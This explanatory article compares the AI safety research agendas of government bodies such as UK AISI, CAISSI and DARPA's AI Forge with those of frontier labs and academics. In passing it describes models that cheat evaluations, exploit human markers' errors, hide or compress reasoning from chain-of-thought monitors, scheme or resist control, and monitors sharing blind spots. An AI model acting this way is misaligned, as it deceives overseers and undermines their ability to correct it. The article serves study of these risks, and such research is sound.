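# How government AI safety research priorities differ from those of AI labs and academics

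## The bodies that set AI safety research priorities and the terms they use

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The field covers both criminals who use chatbots to plan cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue aims nobody gave them. Three groups do or fund most of the work: government institutes and funding agencies, frontier labs, and academics and non-profit researchers. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

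Governments, AI labs and academics seem to have different research priorities. Government bodies have mostly asked for better tests, standards and measurement, and for protection against people who use AI to do harm. Labs and academics have put more of their published effort into getting AI systems to pursue the intended goals, understanding how those systems work internally, and checking work that is too complex for people to judge alone. It is unclear whether this division is real, how large it is, and what causes it. One possible cause is comparative advantage, meaning that each body does the research that requires it to give up the least other work. Governments may also lack the technical staff for some kinds of research, or face political pressure over what their researchers can study. The answer matters for how to spend public money, because a problem that each group leaves to the others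 may get no attention.

### The institutes and their changing names

Britain set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when it hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute that same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) grouped these three together because all were government bodies with technical staff, a remit limited to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. Their work centred on testing AI models, and their functions were research, standards, and cooperation with industry and other countries. The EU's AI Office, set up in early 2024, does some of the same work but also regulates AI across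 the EU's market.

The declaration that governments signed at Bletchley in November 2023, which Araujo and colleagues quote, named both intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Nothing in the diplomacy that founded the institutes confined them to misuse, so if government work later focused more on misuse, the cause came after the declaration.

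An international network of the institutes followed in November 2024. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits its founding to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute at the time. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal measurement agency. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

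All three bodies have since dropped the word "safety" from their names.

| Body | Name at founding | Later names |
|---|---|---|
| British institute (UK AISI) | AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | AI Security Institute, since February 2025 |
| American centre | US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), June 2025; Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), autumn 2026 |
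| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes, November 2024 | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, by February 2026 |

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first American change on 3 June 2025 (Commerce Department, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The centre stayed inside NIST, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month.

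The second change, from CAISI to CAISSI, followed an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). It applies throughout the executive branch, and the Commerce Department is updating its communications to match, according to its *Super Intelligence* page. Reuters had used the agency's full new name by 12 October, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), so the name changed between those two dates. In NIST documents from after the change, an "SI system" is an AI system.

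### Who decides, who pays and who answers to whom

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation within the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff choose their research questions within a remit that ministers set, and taxpayers fund the work. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and over £15 million to give in grants. It describes its purpose as informing governments "so they can keep the public safe", which means its main audience is officials who have decisions to make. AI companies also let it test their models before release.

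Higher levels of government set more of CAISSI's questions. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists six tasks, including guidelines for security, evaluations of national-security risks, and assessments of foreign AI systems. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan had already given the centre seventeen assignments, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Araujo and colleagues recorded the same amount for 2024/25.

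The centre formally reports to the head of NIST, who reports to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, but in practice its reporting line shifted towards the White House during 2026. Reuters, citing The Information, wrote that around April Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre, Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In June the US senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to both officials about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. ABC News reported that by November the centre had no permanent leader and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

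Governments also fund research that they direct less closely. NSF's *Super Intelligence* describes the US National Science Foundation as a major federal funder of such research. The agency chooses among proposals that scientists write, so most of the questions start in universities. A claim about what "government" wants studied therefore depends on whether it refers to an institute's own work or to all the research that a government funds.

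At a frontier lab, executives and research leaders decide what to study. Investors and customers fund the lab, which answers to its board, its shareholders and applicable law. A lab has a commercial reason to do some safety research, since an assistant that ignores instructions is a poor product. It also has full access to its own models, which most outsiders lack. Outside checks on labs are limited in the United States. In September 2026, as ABC News reported, Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies.

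In principle, academics have the most freedom. They can study anything that a grant panel will fund and a conference or journal will accept, and they answer mainly to their peers and to the terms of their grants. Non-profits such as METR, which tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, which works on limiting the harm untrustworthy AI could do, rely heavily on philanthropic donors. They answer to those donors and to their own boards.

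People, money and models often move between government institutes, AI labs and outside researchers. UK AISI's research leaders came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and its grants go to outside teams. NIST reports that CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit. A single paper can involve a government grant, a university author and a lab's unreleased model. Araujo and colleagues noted that critics worried the institutes' close ties to industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

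### The basic terms

Most of the terms are easier to understand with a single example, such as a household AI assistant that reads the family's email, pays the bills and books holidays.

*Alignment* is research on making AI systems try to do what their developers or users intend. For example, an assistant told to get a refund for a flight would be misaligned if it made up a funeral to get the refund instead of giving the airline the facts.

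*Interpretability* is research on explaining a model's behaviour, often from its internal workings. If the assistant throws away a letter from the school as junk, an interpretability researcher looks for the pattern of activity inside the model that led to the decision. Asking the assistant why it did so is less reliable, because the reasons it gives may not be the real ones.

*Scalable oversight* means methods for judging AI outputs that are too complex for people to check unaided. For example, if an AI assistant fills in a forty-page tax return that nobody in the family can audit, a second AI system could look for mistakes and point out one doubtful line at a time for a person to compare with a receipt.

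*AI control* is research on limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it is misaligned. For example, if an AI assistant makes payments for a family, their bank could hold every payment above £200 until a human approves it. That limit protects the family whether or not the assistant can be trusted. Some US documents use the term more broadly.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do or can be made to do. For example, the family could give the assistant a hundred old bills and count how many it would have paid correctly.

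*Misuse* is harm caused by people who use an AI system for cyberattacks, weapons, crime or manipulation. For example, a fraudster might have an AI assistant write a thousand letters in the style of a bank. The assistant is doing what its user intends, so making it better at following users' intentions does not prevent the harm.

*Safeguards* are technical measures meant to stop misuse. The developer can train the model to refuse the fraudster's request, or add a classifier, which is a separate program that screens requests and replies and blocks the letters.

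"Security" is more ambiguous, because it can mean protection from misuse or protection of the AI system itself. Prompt injection is an attack on the system. For example, a stranger hides an instruction in an email, and a family's AI assistant obeys it and forwards their bank statements. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) bulletin separates attacks on AI systems from harms due to misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, but the institutes' names do not make that distinction.

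A few more terms concern the tests themselves. *Uplift* is how much an AI system improves a person's performance at a task over the tools they already had. The task need not be harmful. In December 2025, for example, CAISI was planning uplift studies of ordinary productivity. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating AI-Driven Uplift* (2026), CAISI has asked the public to comment on guidance for running such studies, which is still in draft. *Measurement science*, or metrology, is the study of how to measure validly and state the uncertainty of the result. *Construct validity* is whether a test measures the property it is said to measure. The hundred old bills, for example, may be a fair test of arithmetic but useless for testing honesty.

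### Where the categories overlap

A single test for deception can fall into several categories of safety research. Researchers give a model a task that it can finish only by breaking a rule, then ask it what it did and compare its answer with the record. This is an evaluation because it is a structured test with a score, and it is alignment research because it checks whether the model tries to do what its users intend. If the researchers also look for signs of lying in the model's internal activity, they are doing interpretability research. A company that uses the score to decide how closely to watch the model is working on control.

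Measurement and alignment overlap in the institutes' own descriptions of their work. Under the heading of alignment, UK AISI asks, "How reliably do AI systems behave as intended, and how can we improve this?" The first half of the question calls for measurement and the second for a remedy. A CAISI research post discusses AI agents that cheat in evaluations. This is a measurement problem because cheating spoils the test, but an alignment researcher would study the same transcripts because the agent has done something its users did not want.

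A count that sorts papers by method will put the deception test under evaluation, while one that sorts by purpose will put it under alignment. With enough such papers, the same government work could look like neglect of alignment in the first count and a serious commitment to it in the second.

### What a research agenda is and is not

A *research agenda* is a published statement of the questions a body intends to study or fund. Unlike a regulation, which companies must follow or face penalties, it places no obligations on them. The first-wave institutes cannot issue regulations. CAISI works through voluntary agreements and standards, and its tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

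A lab's safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a company's published rules about which abilities would make a model dangerous and what protections it will add when a model has them. A company may support a decision about a model with a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. Frameworks shape research because a company that promises to act when a model reaches a threshold needs a test for whether it has. But they govern what a company does with its models rather than what it studies, so a lab whose framework is mostly about weapons and hacking can still publish mostly on alignment.

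Finally, research agendas differ from budgets, because a body can list a topic without funding it. If CAISI had split $10 million a year evenly among its seventeen assignments, each would have received less than $600,000, which does not pay for many engineers. UK AISI gives seven examples of its research areas, including cyber misuse, societal resilience, alignment and control, but the list does not show how the £66 million is divided among them.

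## What government research agendas ask for

UK AISI published its research priorities in May 2025, and in June 2026 two American agencies published a list of problems they want universities to solve for national security. The British document covers misuse and measurement at length, and the American one is mostly about making AI dependable enough for military and intelligence work. Both also include research on keeping AI systems to the goals people give them, so alignment is on government agendas as well as those of labs and academics.

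### How UK AISI chooses its topics

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes eleven programmes: six on particular risks, two on measurement and three on solutions. In choosing topics, the institute looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and for risks that the most advanced AI makes much worse. It also looks for solutions that a government-backed research organisation is best placed to deliver.

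The institute's criterion for studying a risk is less strict than its criterion for working on a solution. Governments need only "have a role in addressing" a risk for the institute to study it. The institute doesn't argue that government is the right body for each programme, but for misuse the reason is probably that its partners know things about attackers and criminals that a university department would struggle to find out. Its cyber team works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its crime team works with the Home Office and law enforcement.

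### Six risks

*Cyber misuse* means using AI to carry out or support attacks on computer systems. Researchers start from a plausible attack, work out which abilities a model would need for it, and build tests of those abilities. By May 2025 they had more than 80 automated tests. These can miss what a skilled attacker would get out of a model, so cyber specialists also probe models by hand. The researchers also planned uplift studies, in which less skilled people attempt cyber tasks with an AI model and others attempt them with only the internet.

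*Criminal misuse* covers a wider range of crimes. With other parts of government, the institute wrote requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, reworded them many times and gave them to several models. Another model then graded each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The institute acknowledges that these tests used only single text messages and measured whether a model complied. A model that gives useless advice on embezzlement would therefore do badly without being very dangerous.

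*Dual-use science* concerns AI systems that are good at scientific tasks, since the same skills can be used for medicine or weapons. The agenda names this domain but gives no details of the work. The AI Security Institute explains more generally that it can't publish all its methods and objectives because its work is too sensitive. Measuring government priorities by counting publications will therefore undercount this kind of research.

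*Autonomous systems* covers misuse that escalates out of control, and AI systems that take harmful actions without meaningful human oversight. One set of 50 tasks tests the abilities a system would need to copy itself across the internet. The team also plans to study whether models tend to preserve themselves or resist control, which is an alignment question even though the method is an evaluation.

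*Societal resilience*, new in 2025, concerns what happens as AI spreads through the economy. Its researchers want to track people's overreliance on AI, instability in markets where many AI agents interact, and disruption to jobs. *Human influence* covers persuasion, deception, emotional attachment to chatbots, and steering too subtle for people to notice. In one study, people and a chatbot play a game in which a detective questions another player to work out that player's gender. The researchers tell the other player either to be honest or to deceive, so they can see how well the chatbot misleads people and how well it reads them.

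### Measurement and solutions

The two measurement programmes serve all six domains. *Science of Evaluations* checks the institute's own claims as well as other people's, and develops statistical methods for tests that produce few results. Its staff also want to predict a new model's abilities before anyone tests it. CAISI, the American centre, has published its own list of measurement questions.

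*Capabilities Post-Training* tries to get the best possible performance out of a model by giving it better tools and instructions or further training. If testers bring out only half of what a model can do, a government will underestimate the risk, and an attacker who tries harder may bring out the rest.

Of the solutions programmes, *Safeguard Analysis* deals most directly with misuse. Its staff attack developers' safeguards and advise on how to improve them. They tested early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. They also published AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks for AI agents, and found that leading models complied surprisingly often even when nobody tried to trick them. The programme also covers models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public. Users can retrain these models to stop refusing harmful requests, which makes many ordinary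 safeguards ineffective.

The *Control* programme aims to ensure that the measures limiting harm from a misaligned AI system remain sufficient as systems become more capable. It focuses on AI systems used inside frontier labs, where they may have access to sensitive code and infrastructure.

The *Alignment* programme asks whether people can prevent AI systems from attempting to cause harm in the first place.

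### What the alignment team studies

In a longer post the same month, UK AISI's alignment team wrote that no known technical method is reliable past artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The team attributed this partly to how researchers choose problems. Each problem depends on other people's work, which makes it hard to see which matters most, so researchers drift towards problems that are elegant or easy to test and neglect others that a complete solution would need.

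To address this, the team writes *safety case sketches*, which are outlines of safety cases with gaps where nobody yet has the evidence or proof. The team then tries to turn each gap into a problem that a specialist in another field could recognise, such as a question in game theory or complexity theory (the study of how much computation a problem requires). The institute now pays people in those fields to work on these problems through a grant fund called the Alignment Project.

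The first sketches are about honesty. The team thinks that honesty, in at least some domains, is probably necessary for the safety of systems much more capable than people, because a deceptive system could hide whatever its overseers most need to know. An honest system would also help with further research, since people could ask it whether a plan might cause harm. Honesty is easier to define than most other alignment goals, and researchers can sometimes check it. The team accepts that honesty is not sufficient, since an honest AI researcher can still be wrong.

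It began with *debate*, a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge who may know much less than either of them. The designers want honest and accurate answers to be the winning strategy, so that training the systems to win also trains them to be honest. In the tax return example, one system might claim that a deduction is legal, and the other might point to the line that rules it out. The family then needs to judge only that line rather than all forty pages.

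To show that debate had produced a trustworthy system, a developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training really did teach the systems to play the game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well.
3. The systems will behave similarly once people start using them.
4. Correct answers most of the time are good enough for the purpose.

The second claim faces the *obfuscated arguments* problem. In some debate games, a dishonest debater can build a misleading argument in polynomial time that an honest opponent would need exponential time to refute. Suppose an argument has 50 parts, building it takes 50 × 50 steps, and each part doubles the work of refuting it. The dishonest debater needs 2,500 steps, while the honest one needs 2 to the power of 50, which is more than a quadrillion, and so loses despite being right. When the team published its agenda, it was working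 on a new version of the game, called prover-estimator debate, that was meant to fix this.

The team wants to support such claims with *asymptotic guarantees*. These are proofs that a system will have some property if a process such as training has converged, meaning it has settled into a stable result, given enough data, time and model capacity. The proofs do not show that real training will converge, so the team needs separate evidence for that. Training can fall short if, for example, the model never tries the best behaviour and so can't learn it. The team sees these guarantees as a middle course between experiments on today's models, which may reveal too little about future ones, and a full formal proof of safety, which may be unrealistic.

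Even a successful proof would leave some errors. Learning theory usually guarantees a success rate of 1 − ε, for some small ε. If ε is one in a thousand, a system that answers a million questions will get about a thousand wrong. Standard theory treats those errors as random, in which case most would probably do little damage. But a sufficiently advanced system might be able to choose where it fails, and a thousand chosen failures could be disastrous. This is why the fourth claim needs its own argument, and why the team thinks a good average is not enough when a single dishonest answer could cause serious harm.

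The theory also has to work on real models. The team describes one experiment, "sandwiching", in which a person with an AI assistant tries to match the performance of someone with more expertise. If the pair succeeds, the oversight method has helped the person get good work out of the AI. But researchers can only run this experiment on tasks where a better-informed human is available for comparison, and the team worries that alignment methods may work unusually well on exactly those tasks.

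It is unclear whether debate is the right approach. One commenter on the team's post did not expect it to work, but thought the smaller problems it had led to would still be useful. A team member agreed that some of the results should not depend on debate. Working on these problems seems a reasonable way for a public body to hedge, and it makes this part of the agenda look more like a university's theory programme than the testing the institutes are known for.

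### The American plan

The US government addressed some of the same topics in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. The plan has separate headings for the science of AI, for "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs" and for an "AI Evaluations Ecosystem". According to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the plan prioritises investment in theoretical, computational and experimental research on new kinds of AI. It also calls for a hackathon in which outsiders look for vulnerabilities in AI systems, and for a programme on interpretability, control and robustness under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military.

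According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the plan directs NIST and CAISI to support measurement science, hold meetings on evaluation at least twice a year, and write guidelines that federal agencies can use to test AI systems. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation (NSF) are to pay for places to test AI in sectors such as farming, transport and health care.

The plan justifies the DARPA programme on practical grounds. Breaking Defense quotes it as saying that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. The concern is that the armed forces will be unable to rely on AI, and interpretability is one way they could come to do so.

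### AI Forge

DARPA and NSF launched the AI Forge programme on 1 June 2026, with CAISI as a close partner. The agencies had held a workshop that January with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. The government produced the resulting list of problems, DARPA's *AI Forge*, but the list also reflects what the companies were willing to agree to. It contains fifteen challenges, five under each of three headings.

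The *interpretability* challenges are to:

- find the internal causes of a model's behaviour, well enough to predict what it will do under stress;
- trace a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions, without access to the model's internals;
- automate explanations without producing fluent stories that are false;
- reconstruct why an AI agent took a particular sequence of actions;
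- evaluate scientific results from AI systems that know more than the experts checking them.

The last of these is a problem of scalable oversight, and the document uses that term in describing it.

*AI control* covers keeping models within their operators' intentions, recording where each part of an AI system came from, limiting what agents can do, correcting agents while they work, and testing in ways that predict performance in real use.

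*Adversarial robustness* means that an AI system keeps working properly while under attack. Four of the five challenges concern poisoned training data, attackers that adapt as they go, groups of AI agents in which some are under an enemy's influence, and systems that keep learning after release. The fifth is to find credible ways to measure robustness in all these cases.

The agencies say these problems need public money because companies neglect them. According to DARPA's launch statement, *AI Forge* (2026), many of the most important AI problems for national security "lack immediate commercial applications" and are not the main focus of private industry. The programme's manager, Matthew Marge, gave a somewhat different reason: AI companies have the large models and computing power, universities do deep foundational research, and work that needs both is difficult to pursue in either place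 alone.

DARPA gives no figures for how much companies spend on the fifteen challenges, and its claim fits some of them better than others. Few commercial customers need an AI agent that can work across several levels of security classification without leaking information between them. But any company that sells AI agents has reason to care about poisoned training data, tests that models can recognise as tests, and why an agent did something its user never asked for. DARPA hopes to make the problems attractive enough for frontier labs to invest in. It would be more accurate to say that companies lack a reason to take this work as far as an army needs.

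The two governments also start from different questions. UK AISI asks how likely a harm is and how to prevent it, while AI Forge asks what evidence would justify an official in trusting an AI system they want to use. AI Forge's founders hope the research will speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies, and NSF's Erwin Gianchandani said it would "propel advancements in AI capabilities". AI Forge has no separate challenge for cybercrime, fraud or weapons built with the help of AI, which take up much of the British agenda.

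### What DARPA means by "AI control"

DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building AI systems that "reliably execute human intent". Most researchers would call that alignment, and use "control" only for limiting the harm from a system that may be misaligned.

The first challenge under the control heading covers two kinds of failure that alignment researchers have studied for years. In goal misspecification, the objective that developers train a model on does not capture what they wanted. For example, a household assistant rewarded for an empty inbox might learn to delete bills. In goal misgeneralisation, what a model learned works during training but fails badly in a new situation. DARPA wants models that pursue the intended outcome, detect when a situation is beyond their competence, and stop to ask a person when the stakes are high.

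Other challenges under the same heading concern control in the narrower sense of containing an agent that may be untrustworthy. The document lists "internal misalignment" as a cause of the danger, so it covers alignment in substance, though not under its own heading. A LessWrong post that passed on Marge's letter to universities, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, presented the programme as a way to get "alignment research" into government and military use.

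DARPA's version of alignment is narrower than UK AISI's in one respect. DARPA focuses on whether a system does what its operator intends, on a mission the operator has already chosen. UK AISI's team wants assurance that would still hold for systems far more capable than the people overseeing them. DARPA also mentions such systems, but only as a future that today's research should lay the groundwork for.

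### Money and projects so far

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information issued in June, describes university-led projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year, with several awards a year. The first round had a cap of $1.5 million per project, including salaries and overheads, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. Universities list the cost of computing power separately. Five awards at that cap would cost $7.5 million, three-quarters of CAISSI's annual budget.

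Each university can submit one proposal per round, on one challenge. The lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, and foreign participants in other roles need approval. The results should carry permissive open-source licences, which is unusual for military research. This makes the programme more relevant to AI safety in general, because anyone can use the results.

Universities were keen, and DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request. But in late August 2026, after the first round had closed to applicants, the programme's website showed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. The US government had used AI Forge to set out what it wanted studied, but had not yet shown what it would fund.

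DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months, and the second round, which GovSignals lists on the same website, has nine challenges under four headings. The new heading, AI assurance, covers checking scientific results that exceed human expertise and justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change. The control heading now includes a challenge about AI systems that carry out research and development on their own.

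### Other public funders

Britain's second public funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. UK AISI's alignment team thought this might be too hard to achieve in full. The British government is in effect funding both sides of a technical disagreement, which is sensible when nobody knows which side is right.

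In Canada, government and academics each choose some of the research topics. The government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The National Research Council runs one stream of the institute's research, on government priorities, and CIFAR, a research organisation, runs the other, which funds questions proposed by academics.

The European Commission's priorities look more like the British list of risks. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety. The work covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and wider social risks, along with software for testing AI agents. The AI Office needs ways to assess the models covered by the law it enforces.

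*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a conference that Singapore's government hosted in April 2025. It divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervening after release. It emphasizes alignment and control much more than the European list does, but researchers from universities, labs and institutes in many countries wrote it, and it does not commit Singapore to funding any of this research.

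The table compares the two most detailed agendas by subject, using the ordinary meanings of "alignment" and "control" instead of DARPA's.

| Topic | UK AISI, May 2025 | AI Forge, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and other crime using AI | Two risk domains | No challenge of its own |
| Dangerous uses of science | One risk domain, with details withheld | No challenge of its own |
| Influence on people and society | Two risk domains | None |
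| Safeguards against misuse | Main part of the safeguards programme | None |
| Attacks on AI systems | Part of the safeguards programme | Five challenges on robustness, including its measurement |
| Measurement of AI systems | Two general programmes, plus tests in most risk domains | Predictive tests and robustness benchmarks |
| Alignment | One programme, starting with honesty | One main challenge, under "AI control" |
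| Control | One programme, plus part of the autonomous systems domain | Containment and correction of agents |
| Interpretability | A tool in other programmes | Four challenges |
| Scalable oversight | Debate, within the alignment programme | One challenge on checking scientific results |

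## What lab and academic research agendas ask for

In early 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set out how they thought researchers should make AI safe. All three documents cover misuse and evaluation, as the British government's agenda does, but they give more space to AI systems that pursue goals their developers never intended. Academics have no common agenda, and many work on fairness and accountability rather than alignment.

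### What the labs asked for in 2025

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (January 2025) lists problems that members of the company's alignment team thought were important. Anthropic called the list a "tasting menu" and said it lacked the capacity to work on many of the problems itself. The list therefore shows what Anthropic wanted others to study, which may differ from what it was funding.

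Many of the problems arise because developers can check only fairly superficial aspects of a model's behaviour. If a model could do extreme harm but generally avoids it in the laboratory, that doesn't settle whether it is safe to release widely. Anthropic suggested studying the reasoning behind a model's answers, having a second AI system monitor the model, and finding training methods that still work when the people marking the answers make mistakes.

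Anthropic compares that last problem to a student who is cleverer than the teacher and learns to write answers that get high marks even when the student knows they are wrong. Similarly, a model that can predict a human marker's errors can earn more reward by exploiting them than by answering correctly.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan. The plan sorts risks partly by who is at fault. The user is at fault in misuse, and the AI system is at fault in misalignment, where it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. The plan leaves out honest mistakes because ordinary safety engineering should prevent most of the severe ones. It also leaves out structural risks, such as harm from many AI systems interacting, because a single developer can do little about them.

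Their plan for misalignment has two lines of defence. Developers first try to train a model to have the right goals. They then limit the finished model's access, log its activity and monitor it constantly, as they would an employee who might be a spy. The training depends on *amplified oversight*, their name for scalable oversight. Ideally, the model's output would be judged as well as a person could judge it after understanding every reason behind it and reflecting without limit. Developers then look for situations in which the model would still go wrong and add them to its training.

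Shah and colleagues list four arguments that a developer could use in a safety case:

- *inability*: the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried;
- *supervision*: the developer would notice harmful outputs in time to stop the harm;
- *incentives*: training rewarded the intended goal, so that is the goal the model has;
- *understanding*: researchers know enough about how the model works to certify that its outputs are safe.

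Tests of dangerous abilities, which take up much of the government institutes' time, mainly support the inability argument. Shah and colleagues warn that this argument may soon stop applying. Once a model can do serious harm, its developer needs one of the other arguments, which depend on research into control, alignment and interpretability. This is probably the best reason in the three documents for putting so much effort into misalignment.

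OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) sets out principles more than it lists problems. The company planned to learn from models already in use, layer its defences so that several would have to fail at once, and look for methods that work better as models improve. For example, it had found that AI-written critiques help people notice flaws in a model's answers.

None of the documents gives a budget, but the space each topic gets is a rough guide to its importance.

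| 2025 document | Misuse | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One of seven headings (mostly on attacks that get past a model's safeguards), plus a note on removing dangerous knowledge | Two of seven headings, one on capabilities and one on alignment |
| Shah and colleagues (Google DeepMind) | About 14 pages, compared with 38 on misalignment | About two pages on testing for dangerous abilities, plus stress tests of safeguards and alignment |
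| OpenAI | One of three kinds of failure, but no subsection of its own | One subsection, on measurement |

This understates the labs' work on misuse, because much of it happens under their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria. The frameworks tended to focus on risks the companies had chosen in advance, such as weapons and cyberattacks. For loss of control, the companies typically described open research questions instead of measures they would take. Labs can already respond to a criminal user with refusals, classifiers and bans, though these sometimes fail. They have much less to fall back on if the model itself is the adversary, so it makes sense that misalignment takes up more of the research.

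Anthropic also thought that evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons abilities should take place in secure laboratories, in coordination with governments.

### The labs' plans in 2026

*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) updates Google DeepMind's account. The 2025 paper still describes the overall plan, but the team now works more on changes that reach Gemini, Google's main family of models. The team's topics include monitoring AI agents, aligning current models, interpretability, debate and the theory of agency.

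Shah and Farquhar think projects on evaluating alignment are usually either important or feasible, but not both. Researchers can already automate audits of a model's behaviour, but it is unclear how much these would help against the worst risks. A test that a deceptive model could not fool would be hugely important but seems very hard to build. As a partial answer, their team makes *honeypots*, realistic situations that give a model the chance to sabotage something. Shah and Farquhar guess that these would miss a very competent scheming model but might catch an early one.

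In September, OpenAI's chief scientist described the lab's priorities in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). It distinguishes *goal alignment*, whether an AI system tries to do the task it has been given, from *value alignment*, whether it keeps to good principles in situations it never met in training. Because OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations, Pachocki considers being able to check alignment by experiment "arguably even more important" than the methods for producing it. Measurement is as central to OpenAI's research as it is to the government institutes'.

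OpenAI checks its models mainly by monitoring their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company rewards the model for its results but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there. Pachocki reports that this monitoring is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which OpenAI often has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing anything down.

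The labs have disagreed about how far to trust the chain of thought. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises an April 2025 experiment in which the chain of thought did not always reflect the model's reasoning accurately, which cast doubt on monitoring. Shah and Farquhar accept that this happens but say it tends to happen on easy tasks. They argue that on a hard task the model needs to write out its steps to get the answer, so the text should be informative. That argument seems right for now, but it gets weaker as models learn to do harder tasks without writing out their steps.

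OpenAI also wants to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. In its 2025 plan, Google DeepMind treated automation as a way to speed up alignment research, not as the main aim. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could convince people that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if none of the AI researchers is trying to deceive anyone. Because the AI researchers share weights and training data, they are likely to make the same mistakes, so a hundred studies that agree may be much weaker evidence than they appear.

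Shared mistakes are a problem for AI monitors too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the unverified alignment of AI overseers as a core gap. It also mentions research that combines several control methods and estimates the chance that they succeed together. Suppose two monitors each miss one attack in ten. If their failures are independent, one attack in a hundred will get past both monitors, but if they have the same blind spot, one in ten will.

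Anthropic has not replaced its 2025 list and still refers applicants to it in its call for 2026 research fellows. The closest thing to a newer plan is its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals, most with target dates. As of October 2026, the dated goals covered security, safeguards, monitoring Anthropic's own AI development, and policy. Anthropic had retired the existing version of its alignment goal while it reconsidered which goals were most effective.

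Anthropic still publishes a lot of alignment research. Its alignment blog lists nineteen posts from January to July 2026, and only two are mainly about misuse. At least seven are about building or using tests. One of these describes AuditBench, a set of 56 models in which researchers planted hidden behaviours so that others can test their auditing methods. Anthropic has a separate team for safeguards research, so the blog probably leaves out much of its work on misuse.

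### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

*Weak-to-strong generalisation* is one of the scalable oversight methods on Anthropic's list. Its purpose is to train a model to do a task better than whoever marks its work. Humans may one day be the weaker party, so researchers use a weak model to stand in for them. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 with labels from the much weaker GPT-2. In outline, this kind of experiment has five steps:

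1. Researchers choose a task with known answers and train the weak model on some of them.
2. The weak model labels a new set of questions and gets some wrong.
3. The strong model trains on those labels, including the wrong ones, and never sees the true answers.
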